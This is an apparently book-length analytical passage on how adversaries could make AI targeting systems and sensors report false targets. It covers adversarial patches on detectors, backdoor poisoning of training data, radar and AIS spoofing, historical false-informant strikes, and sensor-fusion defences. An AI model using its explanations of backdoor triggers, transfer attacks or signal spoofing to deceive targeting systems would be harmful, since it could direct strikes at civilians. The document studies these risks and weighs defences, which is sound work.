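A detector searches a whole scene and may report nothing, so an attacker who wants a false target must first get it to report an object. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues worked with YOLO v2, then a widely used public detector. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. For each box, it calculates a confidence that the box contains any object and a probability for each of 80 labels. It multiplies the confidence by the highest probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold.

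Suppose a detector's confidence that a box on a blank wall contains an object is 0.01. Even if a sticker raised the probability of "stop sign" for that box to 1, the product of the two would be only 0.01 and the detector would report nothing. Eykholt and colleagues therefore split their "creation attack" into two stages. The search first raises the confidence that there is an object, then the probability of the chosen label.

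Creating a false stop sign is also easier in one respect than hiding a real one, because the attacker needs only one of the detector's 1,805 boxes to report a sign, rather than having to suppress every box that might.

The researchers stuck several copies of a printed pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. The detector reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs. It was also more sensitive than the hiding attack to the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. The confidence threshold was 0.1, below the detector's default of 0.25, which would have made false signs easier to produce.

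Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, got steadier results outdoors with what they called an appearing attack. They printed a poster 60 centimetres square that YOLO v3, the next version of the detector, identified as a stop sign, and filmed it with ordinary phones. On a cloudy day, the attack worked in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side, and in more than 80 percent at up to 25 metres from straight ahead. In sunshine, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres because the paper reflected the light. When the team drove past the poster at 6 and 30 kilometres an hour, the detector identified it as a stop sign in 63 to 81 percent of frames.

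Zhao and colleagues also created false people and false traffic lights, but gave detailed rates only for the stop sign. The false people are more relevant to weapons, since a sentry gun is likely to have "person" among its labels.

The same team made stickers that hide a real stop sign, and unlike the poster, these worked better from farther away. They succeeded in an average of 70 percent of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 89 percent at 20 to 25 metres. The detector receives less detail from a distant sign, which makes a real sign easier to hide but a false one harder to create, because the poster has to supply all the features used for detection. If this holds for other objects, it should be harder to create a false target than to hide a real one when the sensor is far away.

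Attackers often don't have the deployer's model, so they have to design a pattern on one model and hope it works on another. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running their videos through four detectors they had not used to design the poster. Outdoors, three of the detectors saw the false stop sign in 48, 47 and 56 percent of frames, and the fourth saw it in 8 percent. Indoors, the rates ranged from 0 to 52 percent. An attacker who can't test a pattern on the real system would have little idea which result to expect.

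One of the four detectors reported the false sign in 56 percent of outdoor frames, but the stickers meant to hide real signs fooled it in only 9 percent. The researchers suggest that it was very sensitive to stop signs, so real ones were hard to hide from it and it was easily made to report false ones. A commander who lowers a detector's threshold to find every launcher makes it similarly sensitive, which probably also makes it easier to trick into false reports.

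### Ships, vehicles and radar images

Several defence studies have tested how to hide military targets from image models, rather than how to create false ones. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trained seven classifiers to tell warships from civilian ships (*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, 2020). Four learned from 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships, and three from 93,000 photographs of many kinds of vessel. The team then used another network to design patterns meant to make a frigate look civilian to a classifier, and added them digitally to photographs of six frigates.

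One pattern fooled the classifier it was designed for on five of the six frigates, but it fooled none of the classifiers trained on the larger collection. Another pattern, designed against four classifiers at once, led each of them to label at least two of the six frigates as civilian. Covering the same part of the ship with a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship did not fool the classifiers, so the effect came from the particular pattern and not just from hiding part of the hull. Six photographs are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody painted the patterns on a real ship.

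Løkken and colleagues didn't try to make a cruise ship look like a frigate. That attack could be promising against a system that sorts ships into just two groups, because any error on a cruise ship would produce the label "military". There would be no gap like the one between 90 and 59 percent for the baseball. But a frigate's ability to pass as civilian doesn't prove that the reverse is equally easy. If the classifier relies on guns and radar masts to identify military ships and labels everything else civilian, covering up those features may be easier than imitating them.

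Attacks can also hide vehicles from detectors that use infrared cameras. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested such an attack in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. The detector had been trained on infrared footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and an SUV, filmed from a kilometre or more away. They computed a faint pattern from two of the vehicles and laid it over the whole image. The detector's score for the other seven fell by a median of more than 95 percent. The distance to the vehicle made little difference, because the pattern was added to the camera's data and not to the vehicle.

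To do this in practice, an attacker would need a copy of the model and access to the camera or its data stream. Van Lier and colleagues consider that unlikely because many layers of security protect military systems. They mention fabricating objects as a related aim but didn't test it. An intruder with such access could presumably try to insert false vehicles too, though this would be closer to hacking than to deceiving a sensor from outside.

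Paint doesn't affect a radar image the way it affects a photograph. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in radar images. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 percent to 32 percent, and retraining brought it back to 56 percent. Reflectors scattered at random left the score at 57 percent, so bright spots alone probably didn't produce many false vehicles, although the test didn't count those separately. The researchers considered reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle, partly because they attract attention, but that would help a deceiver who wants to keep analysts busy.

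In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) asked whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full parking lot, and left the answer to future work.

### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, a deceiver adds falsely annotated pictures to the training data, each containing a trigger such as a particular mark. If the annotations label a launcher at the mark, the model may learn to report a launcher wherever the mark appears, even on empty ground. It learns its normal task from the rest of the pictures.

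The deployer will have trouble finding the backdoor with an ordinary test, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger and the model's accuracy looks normal. Retraining may not remove the backdoor if the false examples are still in the data.

Once a backdoor is in place, it has practical advantages over a pattern found by search. The deceiver doesn't need a copy of the finished model. The trigger may also be simpler and easier for a distant camera to pick up, because the model has learned it the same way it learned the shape of a turret, whereas patterns found by search often depend on fine detail.

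The difficulty is getting access, perhaps years before the deceiver wants to use it. Van Lier and colleagues mention that an attacker could reach a military model through insiders at partner organisations or weak points in the supply chain. The same routes could lead to its training data. Even then, success depends on the deployer keeping the false examples, training the model as expected and sending it to the right place.

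### How practical are these attacks?

Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial attacks can work in theory, but argue that they are impractical in most military situations because attackers need knowledge that is hard to get, their patterns fail under real conditions, and simpler methods often work better. Their argument is about hiding targets, but some of it also applies to creating false ones.

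To test how much an attacker's knowledge matters, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten categories. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
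| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with neither the data nor the design still reduced accuracy to 18 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy fell only to 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the weakest attack would disrupt the deployer's operations, but they note that the attacker must still spend time and money collecting and labeling enough pictures to build a substitute model. The experiment gives little reason to think that secrecy alone protects a model.

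The experiment provides less evidence about false targets, because it counted any wrong label as a success. In the attack without knowledge, the classifier was wrong on 82 percent of pictures. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get about 9 percent. A search aimed at one label should do better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better. It also altered the digital files directly, so it didn't test whether the patterns would still work when printed or in bad light.

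The false stop sign of Zhao and colleagues is closer to the deceiver's situation, since it had to produce a particular label and worked to some extent on unfamiliar detectors. But stop signs are common and standardised, and many public detectors recognise them. A military detector may have been trained on secret pictures of equipment that the deceiver has never photographed from above. Limited knowledge of the detector is therefore probably a more serious obstacle to faking a launcher than to faking a stop sign.

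#### Distance and time

Zhang and colleagues also tested printed patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They worked with complete knowledge of three detectors. In digital tests, the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. In the real world, the patterns stopped working when the drone was more than about 100 feet up, because the camera could no longer capture their details. The researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be as big as a football field to work against distant sensors.

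This problem also affects false targets, and the stop-sign results on distance suggest it could be worse for them. But while someone hiding a vehicle has to fit the pattern on or around it and may need to move the vehicle, a deceiver can choose a fixed surface such as a warehouse roof or a field. That makes size less of an obstacle, though an analyst could also easily notice a huge coloured pattern. Distance offers little protection to a sentry gun or a low-flying drone that images objects from a few dozen metres away.

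A pattern can create false targets in video even if it rarely works. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, the detector would still find it about once every 3.3 seconds, which could be enough for software to follow the vehicle. By the same calculation, a pattern that made a false target appear in only 1 percent of frames would produce a false report about every 3.3 seconds.

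The deployer's rules determine whether the system passes on a false detection. A system that passed on every detection would regularly send false ones. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a real system would usually act only on an object detected in a majority of frames. Under that rule, the least successful of their stickers, which worked in 25 percent of frames, would fail, while the roadside poster of Zhao and colleagues, which worked in 63 to 81 percent, would succeed.

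#### Feedback and cheaper methods

A deceiver who can't see the labels the deployer's model produces will find it hard to improve a pattern by trial and error. A strike would confirm that something had worked, but if none came, the detector might have ignored the pattern, a person might have rejected the report, or the deployer might have had no missile available. Someone hiding a tank has a similar problem, but can choose a pattern that works against many models and accept any wrong label.

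For many false targets, too, a deceiver can use a simpler method than an adversarial attack. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared ways to stop software from identifying a speaker. An adversarial attack reduced correct identifications from 82 to 70 percent, but lowering the quality of the recording reduced them to 32 percent. A deceiver who wants an enemy to waste missiles can use a dummy launcher, which doesn't require a copy of the enemy's model and may work on several models at once.

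A decoy is a poor substitute for an adversarial pattern when the object has to keep looking civilian to the people around it. People would not board a bus with an inflatable gun on the roof, but they might carry a bag with a strange pattern or walk past a poster. The deceiver can also hand out the bags or put up the poster in public, without getting near the deployer's equipment. The existence of cheaper decoys is therefore a much weaker reason to dismiss adversarial patterns when the attack is meant to make the deployer kill civilians.

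The argument that these attacks are impractical is strongest for distant sensors and for deceivers who only want to waste ammunition, and weakest for a weapon that fires at short range with little checking. These experiments do not prove that anyone could reliably fool such a weapon, because none of the researchers tried it on a fielded system.

### Detecting the pattern

If strange patterns can fool a model, the deployer can train a second model to detect them. Van Etten took ten patterns that other researchers had designed to hide people and aircraft and placed them digitally on satellite pictures. His detector found them with an F1 score of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases that a system finds.

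That result was for patterns used to train the detector. Van Etten then made a more varied set of 24 patterns for hiding vehicles in drone pictures, and trained a new patch detector on ten of them. Its average score over all 24 was 0.68. By his published figures, it averaged about 0.75 on the ten training patterns and 0.64 on the other fourteen.

The new detector still did better than his vehicle detector, which scored 0.55 on unaltered vehicles. Most of the patterns were easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. But two black-and-white patterns scored only 0.13 and 0.12, probably because the training set consisted mostly of coloured ones. An attacker who can guess what a patch detector has learned will try a different kind of pattern.

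A patch detector could be more useful against false targets than against hidden ones. If it finds a pattern where a launcher has been reported, the deployer has a specific reason to doubt the report. Van Etten's figures don't measure this use, since all his patterns were meant to hide vehicles or get one kind mistaken for another. Large patterns were easier to find in his tests, and creating a false target for a distant sensor would probably take a large one.

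Other defences change the model or the picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest examining each picture at several sizes, because a pattern that works at one scale will probably fail at others. They also tried keeping spare models in case an enemy stole the one in use, but splitting the training data three ways made each model weaker. Accuracy under attack fell to 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels before analysis made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's normal accuracy by 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues also expect a second type of sensor to expose many printed patterns.

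The pattern-based defences would do little against a good dummy launcher, which has no strange pattern to find. A patch detector could even help an enemy hide its real launchers. If the deployer automatically rejected every report with a suspicious pattern, the enemy could paint such patterns on them.

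## False signals and false reports that drew real strikes

Altering an object so that a model misidentifies it is one way to fabricate a target. Another is to put false information into the other sources armies use to find targets, such as radar echoes, ships' radio messages, phone signals and informants' reports. Maven Smart System shows several of these sources on one map, so a false echo or a wrongly attributed phone could appear beside a correct detection from a drone.

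### Radar returns, ship positions and phones

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after time t implies a distance of ct/2. If a deceiver's transmitter receives the pulse and sends back a copy after a short delay, the radar detects an object beyond the transmitter, where there may be nothing. A delay of 10 microseconds adds 1.5 kilometres. Many radars also work out speed from the change in frequency that movement causes in the echo, and a transmitter can imitate that too. A cruder method is to put metal reflectors on a small boat so that its echo is as strong as a ship's.

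The analyst sees only a symbol with a position, course and speed, which software produces from a series of echoes. If the false echoes shift at the pace of a real aircraft, the symbol moves like one. It looks genuine, and an engineer who checked the radar would find no fault, because the antenna really did receive a signal of the right shape at the right moment.

Ships regularly broadcast their identity number, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a public tracking system meant to prevent collisions. Websites plot the messages that receivers on shore and on satellites pick up. The standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. A ship's own equipment can broadcast a false position, another transmitter can use the ship's number, or someone can send invented messages to a website that collects data from volunteers. The analyst then sees a named vessel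 on a plausible course, displayed in the same format as the real ships nearby. A deployer hunting for a particular ship could follow its number to a different one, and false positions for warships could cause a crisis between states.

A mobile network identifies a phone by numbers stored in the SIM card and the handset, which don't show who is holding it. To connect a phone to a wanted man, analysts need other evidence, such as a recording of his voice or an informant's word. After that, the map may show his name wherever the phone goes. If he gives the phone to a cousin, the phone's location is still accurate, and the cousin may even call some of the same people. If he hands it over to draw a strike away from himself, he induces a false positive without needing any technical skill.

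A radar echo, an AIS message or a phone signal shows only that a radio signal arrived. Operators infer from it that a hostile ship or a wanted man is at that spot, and a deceiver can make that inference wrong even when the signal is measured correctly. An informant can cause the same error with a false report and no equipment, and the best-documented cases are of this kind.

### British reports of where German missiles landed

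In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, an early kind of cruise missile, at London. V-2 rockets followed in September. The Germans asked their agents in London to report when and where the weapons landed so that launch crews could correct their aim. But British intelligence controlled those agents and used them to send false information about where earlier shots had landed. The deception didn't invent a target, since the Germans already meant to hit London.

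In a memoir quoted in *Double cross*, a statistical study of the V-2 impacts, the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones described the problem of what agents should tell the Germans about where bombs had landed. Accurate reports would help the enemy, but German reconnaissance photographs could expose false ones, and then the agents would be useless for later deceptions. Jones realised that a photograph shows where a bomb landed but not when. The agents could therefore report the real locations of bombs that had flown too far, with the times of bombs that had fallen short. A German officer who matched a reported time to a launch would conclude that the bomb launched then had overshot, and would shorten the range.

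According to J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee in charge of the double agents, the British told the Germans about real V-2 impacts in central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. They wanted to save lives by moving the impacts away from the most crowded districts. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, give the population density of inner London in 1944 as 10,373 people per square kilometre north of the Thames and 6,842 south of it. The V-1s came mostly from the south and south-east, so a bomb that fell short was more likely to land in the less crowded half.

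The Germans could check their agents' reports against radio transmitters carried by some V-1s, which indicated that the bombs were tending to fall short. On a captured German map, someone had noted the conflict and decided that the agents were particularly reliable and that something must be wrong with the radio method. Photographs of London might have helped, but British fighters were so effective that Germany obtained none between January 1941 and 10 September 1944.

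Historians still dispute whether the lie changed where the weapons fell. Masterman claimed that the average impact point of the V-2s moved east by about two miles a week for four weeks in early 1945. MI5, the British security service, told Churchill much the same, and its authorised history suggests that 1,300 more people would have died without the deception. *Double cross* disputes this using 1,115 recorded V-2 impacts. The rockets aimed at London were so inaccurate that it took a circle 30 kilometres in radius to contain about 99 percent of them, and the claimed shift was no larger than random shifts in other directions at other times.

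Inaccuracy alone wouldn't hide a shift of eight miles (about 13 kilometres). With the standard deviation in the study, 10 kilometres in each direction, the average position of 50 rockets should vary by only about 1.4 kilometres. A better reason for doubt is that the researchers saw no clear eastward movement among the rockets in the London cluster. Much of the apparent movement came from strikes on distant places such as Norwich. The researchers could still have missed some real movement if the rockets that strayed furthest east fell outside the cluster.

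Evans and Delaney also conclude that deception made no significant difference to the V-1 attacks, partly because German missile officers said they hadn't changed their aiming points. The British almost certainly deceived the Germans, but the deception may not have changed where the missiles fell.

### The Khost convoy, December 2001

On 20 December 2001, US aircraft bombed a convoy near Khost in eastern Afghanistan. Local leaders said the passengers were tribal elders on their way to Kabul, where Hamid Karzai was to take office two days later as the US-backed interim leader. An Afghan news agency counted 65 dead, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Liabilities of using Afghan informants* gave an estimate of 50.

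The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Gulab Din, a tribal leader from neighbouring Paktia province, accused the head of Khost's administration, the warlord Padshah Khan Zadran (also written Pacha Khan or Bacha Khan), of supplying the false information. The alleged motive was to get rid of local rivals. Zadran's brother told The Independent that nobody in the family had informed on the convoy, and that all the dead were Arabs fighting for Osama bin Laden.

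Survivors said that Padshah Khan's men had stopped them at a roadblock minutes before the bombing, according to RFE/RL (2002). An exile from Paktia told The Christian Science Monitor that a rival leader had forced the convoy off the main road and into the mountains. If both accounts are right, the deceiver may have controlled what the aircrew saw as well as the tip the Americans received. A line of vehicles on a mountain road at night would have seemed to confirm a tip about fleeing Taliban leaders, although it didn't show who was in the cars.

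People in Kabul could presumably have said which guests were travelling from Khost, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them. Padshah Khan had a reason to lie about which local men were Taliban, but his official position probably also made him easier to believe, since someone in that post would normally know.

The American account changed. The Pentagon first said that the vehicles carried Taliban leaders. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, said that the convoy had fired on US aircraft before they struck it, according to VOA's *US Military Commander* (2001). A survivor told The Independent that nobody in the convoy had fired a shot. Two days after the attack, officials still called the target legitimate, but they no longer ruled out that the dead were elders and promised an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tones Down Denials of a Mistake* (2001). Four months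 later, when the US embassy turned away a delegation from Khost that wanted answers, Dawn reported that Karzai had called the attack a mistake that killed innocent elders.

The evidence that the aircraft hit the wrong people is fairly strong, but the evidence that Padshah Khan lied is weaker because it comes largely from his rivals and from people who suspected him after the event. The accusation does fit a wider pattern. A July 2002 New York Times investigation, cited by RFE/RL, found that some Afghan factions were deliberately giving US forces false information about their rivals. TIME's *When Bad Information Kills People* quotes Taj Mohammed Wardak, the governor in Gardez, as saying that after such errors his side checked each tip "three, maybe four times". Repeated checks help only if some of them use sources outside the faction that supplied the tip.

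### Azizabad, August 2008

Seven years after Khost, another local feud may have influenced an American raid on the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) gives the fullest account. ArmorGroup, a private security company, guarded building work at the nearby Shindand airbase and hired its guards through two warlords it called Mr White and Mr Pink. Pink killed White in December 2007, and White's brother, "Mr White II", took over his business.

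On 21 August 2008, two local informants told a US Army sergeant that Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander on the US target list, would attend a meeting that night at White II's home. A Marine officer checked with another American officer, who said that White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq was trying to arrange a deal with him, which matched what the informants had said earlier. That night the informants phoned to pass on word that Sadeq had arrived, and the American and Afghan troops received final approval for the raid.

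The second officer's reply made the tip more credible, but it supported only the background, not the claim that Sadeq would be there that night. Anyone who knew the family could have built a false tip around a real relationship. The timing of the raid depended on the report of Sadeq's arrival, which came through the same two informants as the original tip.

The troops came under heavy fire as they approached, and an AC-130 gunship and an unmanned aircraft then attacked the village. A US military investigation led by Brigadier General Michael Callan found that about 55 people died, 22 of them hostile fighters. An earlier US-led inquiry had recognised only six civilian deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the military called claims of up to 90 unsubstantiated. The dead included White II and seven guards who worked for ArmorGroup or a sister company that cleared mines under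 a United Nations contract.

Within days, an employee of the sister company wrote in an email that people believed the informant belonged to Pink's militia and had pointed out White II's compound. He added, "You got to hand it to Pink, pretty shrewd." Karzai's spokesman also blamed false information from a personal feud. According to press reports that the committee cites, Pink and White II were competing for contracts at the airbase and for drug-smuggling routes into Iran. An Afghan court convicted Pink of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death in February 2009, but the verdict didn't stand. Callan rejected the story of a feud as "disingenuous, without merit, and concretely disputed" by his evidence.

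American forces could have found out more about White II before the raid. The senior Army intelligence officer at the nearby base, who had arrived in July, told the committee he hadn't known that White II supplied guards to the airbase. If he had known, armed men at the house would have seemed less suspicious, and someone might have asked who wanted White II dead. The raid might still have gone ahead, because another source had told the sergeant that White II gave money to Taliban commanders.

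The weapons the troops found afterwards don't settle the question either. A man who supplied armed guards would probably have rifles and ammunition at home, and his guards might well shoot at strangers approaching in the dark. Anti-tank mines are harder to explain. The tip may have been true, in which case Pink gained from the raid without having to arrange it. Human Rights Watch (2009) criticised Callan's methods, so his rejection of the feud explanation isn't conclusive, but Azizabad is still weaker evidence of a successful lie than Khost is.

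### Galkayo, September 2016

The strike of 28 September 2016 in Somalia also involved two local rivals, Puntland and Galmudug. These semi-autonomous regions had often fought over territory, and both have forces around the town of Galkayo. American troops were supporting a patrol of Puntland's security forces when it came under fire.

U.S. Africa Command said in *U.S. self-defense strikes in Somalia* (2016) that the patrol was on an operation against a bomb-making network of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that both regions oppose. It said al-Shabaab fighters attacked the patrol and US forces killed nine of them in its defence. The command also denied that the strike killed any non-combatants. A Puntland police officer also identified the dead as al-Shabaab, according to TRT World's *Somalia seeks explanation after US 'friendly fire' strike* (2016).

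Somalia's government said that American aircraft had hit Galmudug's forces. It feared that the Americans had acted on a false tip from Puntland, according to the Associated Press' *Somalia accuses US over airstrike* (2016). Officials in Galmudug, a regional rival of Puntland, accused Puntland of duping the United States into the attack, according to Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab*.

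In November, U.S. Africa Command (2016) withdrew the claim that the dead were al-Shabaab. It concluded that they belonged to a local militia, but that the strike was lawful because they had attacked the patrol. The published conclusions don't address whether Puntland lied. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) later described the victims as friendly forces.

The accounts disagree about how many people died as well as about who they were:

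| Account | Deaths | Description of the dead |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Africa Command, first statement | 9 | Al-Shabaab fighters |
| Police officer quoted by TRT World | "More than a dozen" | Al-Shabaab members |
| Somali government, reported by Associated Press | 13 | Somali soldiers |
| U.S. Africa Command, after its review | 10 | Local militia |
| Shabibi | Up to 22 | Friendly forces |

Galmudug or the national government could have said whose fighters were in the area. The US military said it had coordinated the strike with the Somali government, but the cabinet said the authorities had known nothing about it, according to DW's *Somalia seeks explanation for US strike* (2016). There may also have been little time to ask during the firefight.

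US forces struck at Puntland's request and on "their own assessment of the situation", in the command's words. That assessment could have confirmed that the patrol was under fire and could not get away. Identifying the attackers' group from a distance would have been much harder, and the Americans probably depended on their partners for that. Puntland's forces may have lied about which group it was, or they may have believed what they said. A partner who wanted to deceive the Americans would only have had to misidentify the other side in a real fight.

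### Public evidence of attacks on models

Ordinary lies have very probably led armed forces to strike the wrong people. At Khost and Galkayo, US forces attacked people they had mistaken for the enemy, and in both places a local partner had the motive and the means to mislead them. But nobody has proved beyond dispute that the partner lied in either case, and a lie is even more doubtful at Azizabad. The wartime deception of Germany is well documented, except for its effect.

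None of the four cases involved an adversarial input to a model. In all four, people rather than software accepted the false information, and Maven had not yet reached Somalia at the time of the Galkayo strike. No confirmed public case of a strike caused by an adversarial input is widely known, but one may have happened, and possibly no one has searched the records of past strikes for one.

Outsiders often can't tell whether software contributed to a strike, which is the first obstacle to finding a case. In 2026, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Shabibi reports that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified. The software's part in a single attack can also stay secret for years,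 as it did at Barisha.

After the strike on a school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, and in late March 2026 they were still waiting for an official explanation, according to Livingstone. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people who had relied on outdated information. Nothing in the article suggests deception. The military experts Albergotti consulted didn't know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision review of the site before the attack.

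Even an investigator who knew that a model had contributed would need the original image and the version of the model that processed it. The strike may have destroyed the altered object, and what survived might look like an ordinary bag or poster. A deployer that found the cause would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would show other enemies that the method works. The deceiver would usually want secrecy too, to be able to use the pattern again.

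Under these conditions, the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such strike has happened. Suppose someone believes there is a 20 percent chance that at least one has happened, and that the public would have had a 10 percent chance of learning its cause. The lack of a public case then lowers that first estimate only to about 18 percent.

Secrecy isn't evidence that such attacks are happening, though, because the public record would look the same if nobody had ever tried one. Deceivers have also had little reason to try while they could get the same result by phoning in a false report to an ally who trusted them.

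## When a second sensor corrects the error and when it repeats it

A deployer that doubts a report can check it with a different kind of sensor. If a camera's software misidentifies a poster as a launcher, radar will not detect a launcher there, and if radar picks up a false echo, a camera will show no object at that location. But if the second sensor makes the same mistake, the deployer will trust the false report more than before.

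### Cross-cueing and fusion

Cross-cueing means using one sensor's report to direct a second sensor to the same place for confirmation. For example, a radar satellite reports a vehicle in a field, and a drone flies over to film it. Zhang and colleagues expect that if an enemy sets out metal reflectors, the bright spots in the radar image might similarly lead the deployer to send an optical sensor. In the region with 10,000 vehicles, Sensor A reports about 109 of them, so a second sensor would check only those places. It would never check the launcher that Sensor A missed, so cross-cueing used this way can remove false reports but can't recover missed targets.

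With fusion, all of the sensors may search the whole region, and the system combines what they find. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, distinguishes two main kinds. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares their detections. It might treat a box from the camera and a box from the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as the same object if the boxes overlap enough. In early fusion, software first combines the raw or lightly processed data, and a single detector analyzes the result. Early fusion can pick up combinations of clues that neither sensor would reveal alone, but it leaves no separate detections to compare when a report looks doubtful.

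### Three rules for combining two reports

Suppose the deployer adds Sensor B, which has the same error rates as Sensor A. It reports 90 percent of launchers and 1 percent of other vehicles. Suppose also that the sensors' errors are independent, so that if Sensor A is wrong about a vehicle, Sensor B is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

The strictest rule accepts a target only if both sensors report it. It accepts 81 percent of the launchers (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01 percent of the other vehicles (0.01 × 0.01), which gives about 8 true reports and 1 false one. The most permissive rule accepts a report from either sensor, so it finds almost every launcher but also accepts the false reports of both sensors.

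| Rule | Launchers reported, of 10 | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A alone | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Both must report | about 8 | about 1 | about 89% |
| Either may report | about 10 | about 199 | about 5% |

The third rule weighs the evidence from both sensors. A report from either sensor multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 90, and the lack of a report divides them by about 10. If only one sensor reports, the odds rise from about 1:1,000 to about 1:110, which is still a poor reason to fire. When two equally good sensors give only yes-or-no reports, this rule therefore gives the same result as one of the other rules, depending on how much evidence the deployer requires.

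When a system combines scores from two sensors, a very high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. This helps the system find a launcher that trees hide from one sensor, but it also helps a deceiver. If the system averages the two scores and accepts anything above 0.6, an altered lorry that scores 0.98 on Sensor A and 0.25 on Sensor B is accepted with an average of 0.615.

Requiring both sensors to agree is the best of the three rules against induced false positives, since the deceiver has to fool both. But the deployer then misses about two launchers instead of one, and an enemy who wants to hide a launcher has to fool only one sensor. If either sensor's report is enough, hiding a launcher requires fooling both sensors, but creating a false target requires fooling only one. A deployer can get some of the benefit of both rules by accepting either sensor's report when deciding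 where to look and requiring both to agree when deciding where to fire.

With three sensors, a majority vote is a compromise. If all three are independent and as good as Sensor A, requiring at least two to report a launcher finds 9.7 launchers on average, with about 3 false reports. Both figures are better than Sensor A's alone, but a deceiver can succeed by fooling any two sensors.

### What happens when the deceiver alters 50 vehicles

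A deceiver now alters 50 civilian vehicles so that Sensor A reports 80 percent of them, or 40, as military targets. Sensor A's false reports rise to about 139, and its precision falls to about 6 percent.

If the alteration has no effect on Sensor B, B reports only 1 percent of those 40 vehicles, which is less than one. When both sensors must report, precision is still about 85 percent, so the second sensor removes almost all of the attack's effect. But if the alteration works equally well on Sensor B, both sensors report 32 of the altered vehicles and precision falls to about 20 percent, meaning that about four out of five "confirmed" launchers are false.

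The result depends on one number: how likely Sensor B is to report an altered vehicle that Sensor A has already reported.

| Chance that Sensor B repeats the error | Altered vehicles that both sensors report | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | about 85% |
| 10% | 4 | about 62% |
| 50% | 20 | about 28% |
| 80% | 32 | about 20% |

Even a 10 percent chance that Sensor B will repeat the error does a lot of damage, but a tester who saw it reject nine out of ten altered vehicles might think it was working well.

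Adding more sensors gives little protection if the same alteration fools them too. If a third sensor is also fooled 80 percent of the time and all three must agree, precision rises only from 20 to 22 percent, and the deployer misses nearly one more launcher. If the alteration has no effect on the third sensor, precision rises to about 96 percent.

The 89 percent figure without deception is also a best case, because real sensors tend to share some accidental errors. For example, a lorry carrying a long tube may resemble a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image.

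### How sensors lose their independence

A good decoy can fool several sensors because they measure related things. A full-size metal copy of a launcher has roughly the right shape for both a camera and a radar. Imitating the launcher's heat and radio signals as well costs more and adds details the deceiver can get wrong. Against such a decoy, a sensor that detects whether the vehicle ever moves or communicates may be more useful than a third sensor that responds to its shape.

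Two models trained on the same data can share weaknesses even if different companies built them. Their training data need not be identical, since the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could fool a model without access to its training data or design. Running a second model on the same camera's pictures is therefore weak protection. A backdoor could even affect models for different sensors if an annotator labels matching visible and infrared pictures together, because one false label can then enter the training data of both.

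A cue can also make the second sensor less strict. If the operator of Sensor B knows that Sensor A has reported a launcher, the operator may lower the threshold to avoid missing it. At the lower setting in the earlier example, a sensor finds every launcher but also reports about 5 percent of everything else as launchers. Sensor B now confirms all 9 of Sensor A's launchers instead of 8, but it also confirms about 5 of the false reports instead of 1. Precision falls from 89 to 64 percent, even without any deception. Lowering the threshold may be reasonable if the deployer treats the confirmation as weaker evidence, but the map may show the same symbol for confirmations at either threshold.

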